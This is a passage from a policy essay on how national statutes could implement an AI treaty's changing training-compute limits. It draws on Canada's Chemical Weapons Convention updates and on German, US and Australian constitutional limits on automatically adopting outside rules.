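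Canada used what looks like the best method and still had trouble. The *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act* (Minister of Justice, Canada, 1995) defined the convention to include later changes, so the new chemicals should have become illegal automatically. But the act also contained a copy of the old list. Because the act specified that the convention prevailed over the copy, the outdated list mostly caused confusion. Deleting it took more than four years. A bill to do so had reached second reading by March 2020 but did not become law. In the debate on a later version, an opposition MP whose party supported the change blamed the delay on the government's decisions to suspend Parliament in 2020 and call an election in 2021 (*House of Commons Hansard #269*, openparliament.ca, 2023). *An Act to amend the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act* (Parliament of Canada, 2024)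 removed the list.

The Canadian government told the House of Commons that the new chemicals had needed authorisation since 7 June 2020, but the Canada Treaty Series lists 5 February 2021 as the date the change took effect for Canada. A defendant accused of making one of them between those dates could have argued that the requirement did not yet apply. An AI statute that updates automatically should therefore require an official notice that states the new limit and its starting date.

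The same debate shows why a list should never replace a general ban. In August 2020, two months after the new list took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a Novichok agent that the list did not cover. The poisoning still violated the CWC, which bans using any toxic chemical as a weapon. An ASI treaty likewise needs its general ban to cover a project that stays under every numerical limit.

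### Why some constitutions resist automatic updates

A law that automatically adopts a treaty body's new limits lets outsiders decide what counts as a crime. In the United States, the ruling in *NRDC v. EPA* suggests that courts would not enforce such limits until the federal government adopted them.

Germany's constitution requires the law to define a crime before anyone commits it. In 2016 the Constitutional Court struck down a criminal provision on beef labelling that punished violations of EU rules, because the statute let a ministry decide which violations were crimes. The court held that parliament had to decide that itself. Australian regulations generally cannot automatically adopt later changes to an outside document unless an act of Parliament allows it.

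The objection that automatic adoption is undemocratic is stronger against the MIRI draft than against the Montreal Protocol. Canada has a vote on adjustments to the Protocol. If Canadian law automatically adopted the MIRI draft's limits, officials answering to the US and Chinese governments could criminalize a Canadian researcher's work without any Canadian having voted on it.

Supporters of automatic updates can reply that countries already accept something similar. Canada's export rules cover missile technology on a list that an informal group of governments maintains, "as amended from time to time", according to the Canada Gazette's *Order Amending the Export Control List* (2021). But Canada belongs to that group, and the list affects a few specialised exporters, while AI limits could affect a whole industry.

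### Writing a statute around a moving limit

A legislature can accept changes in advance if it decides how far they may go. A national statute could provide:

> "The training limit" means the limit set in the treaty. If the parties change that limit, the change takes effect the day after the minister publishes it. But a change that raises the limit, or lowers it below 10^22 FLOP, has no effect until Parliament approves it.

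This gives researchers notice and keeps the largest decisions with elected politicians. If the treaty body lowered the limit from 10^24 FLOP just fast enough to offset better algorithms, the limit would reach 10^22 FLOP in roughly two and a half to four years, and Parliament would then have to vote. Countries whose courts reject even this much delegation could write yearly reductions into the statute, so that the legislature would have voted for each limit.

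Keeping the changing number out of the criminal law may be easier still. The MIRI draft already requires approval for every training run above 10^22 FLOP. A statute could make it a crime to exceed 10^22 FLOP without approval or to break the conditions of an approval, and that definition would stay the same when the treaty's upper limit fell. Officials would stop approving runs above the new limit. The statute should let them refuse runs above whatever limit the treaty currently sets and withdraw approvals they have already given. Otherwise, a company could finish a year-long run approved under the old limit.

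This method should work in most of the countries in the table, because their courts are used to licensing systems whose conditions change. It stops working once 10^22 FLOP is too high a threshold for approval. A legislature would then have to lower the threshold, which would bring in many more universities and small companies.
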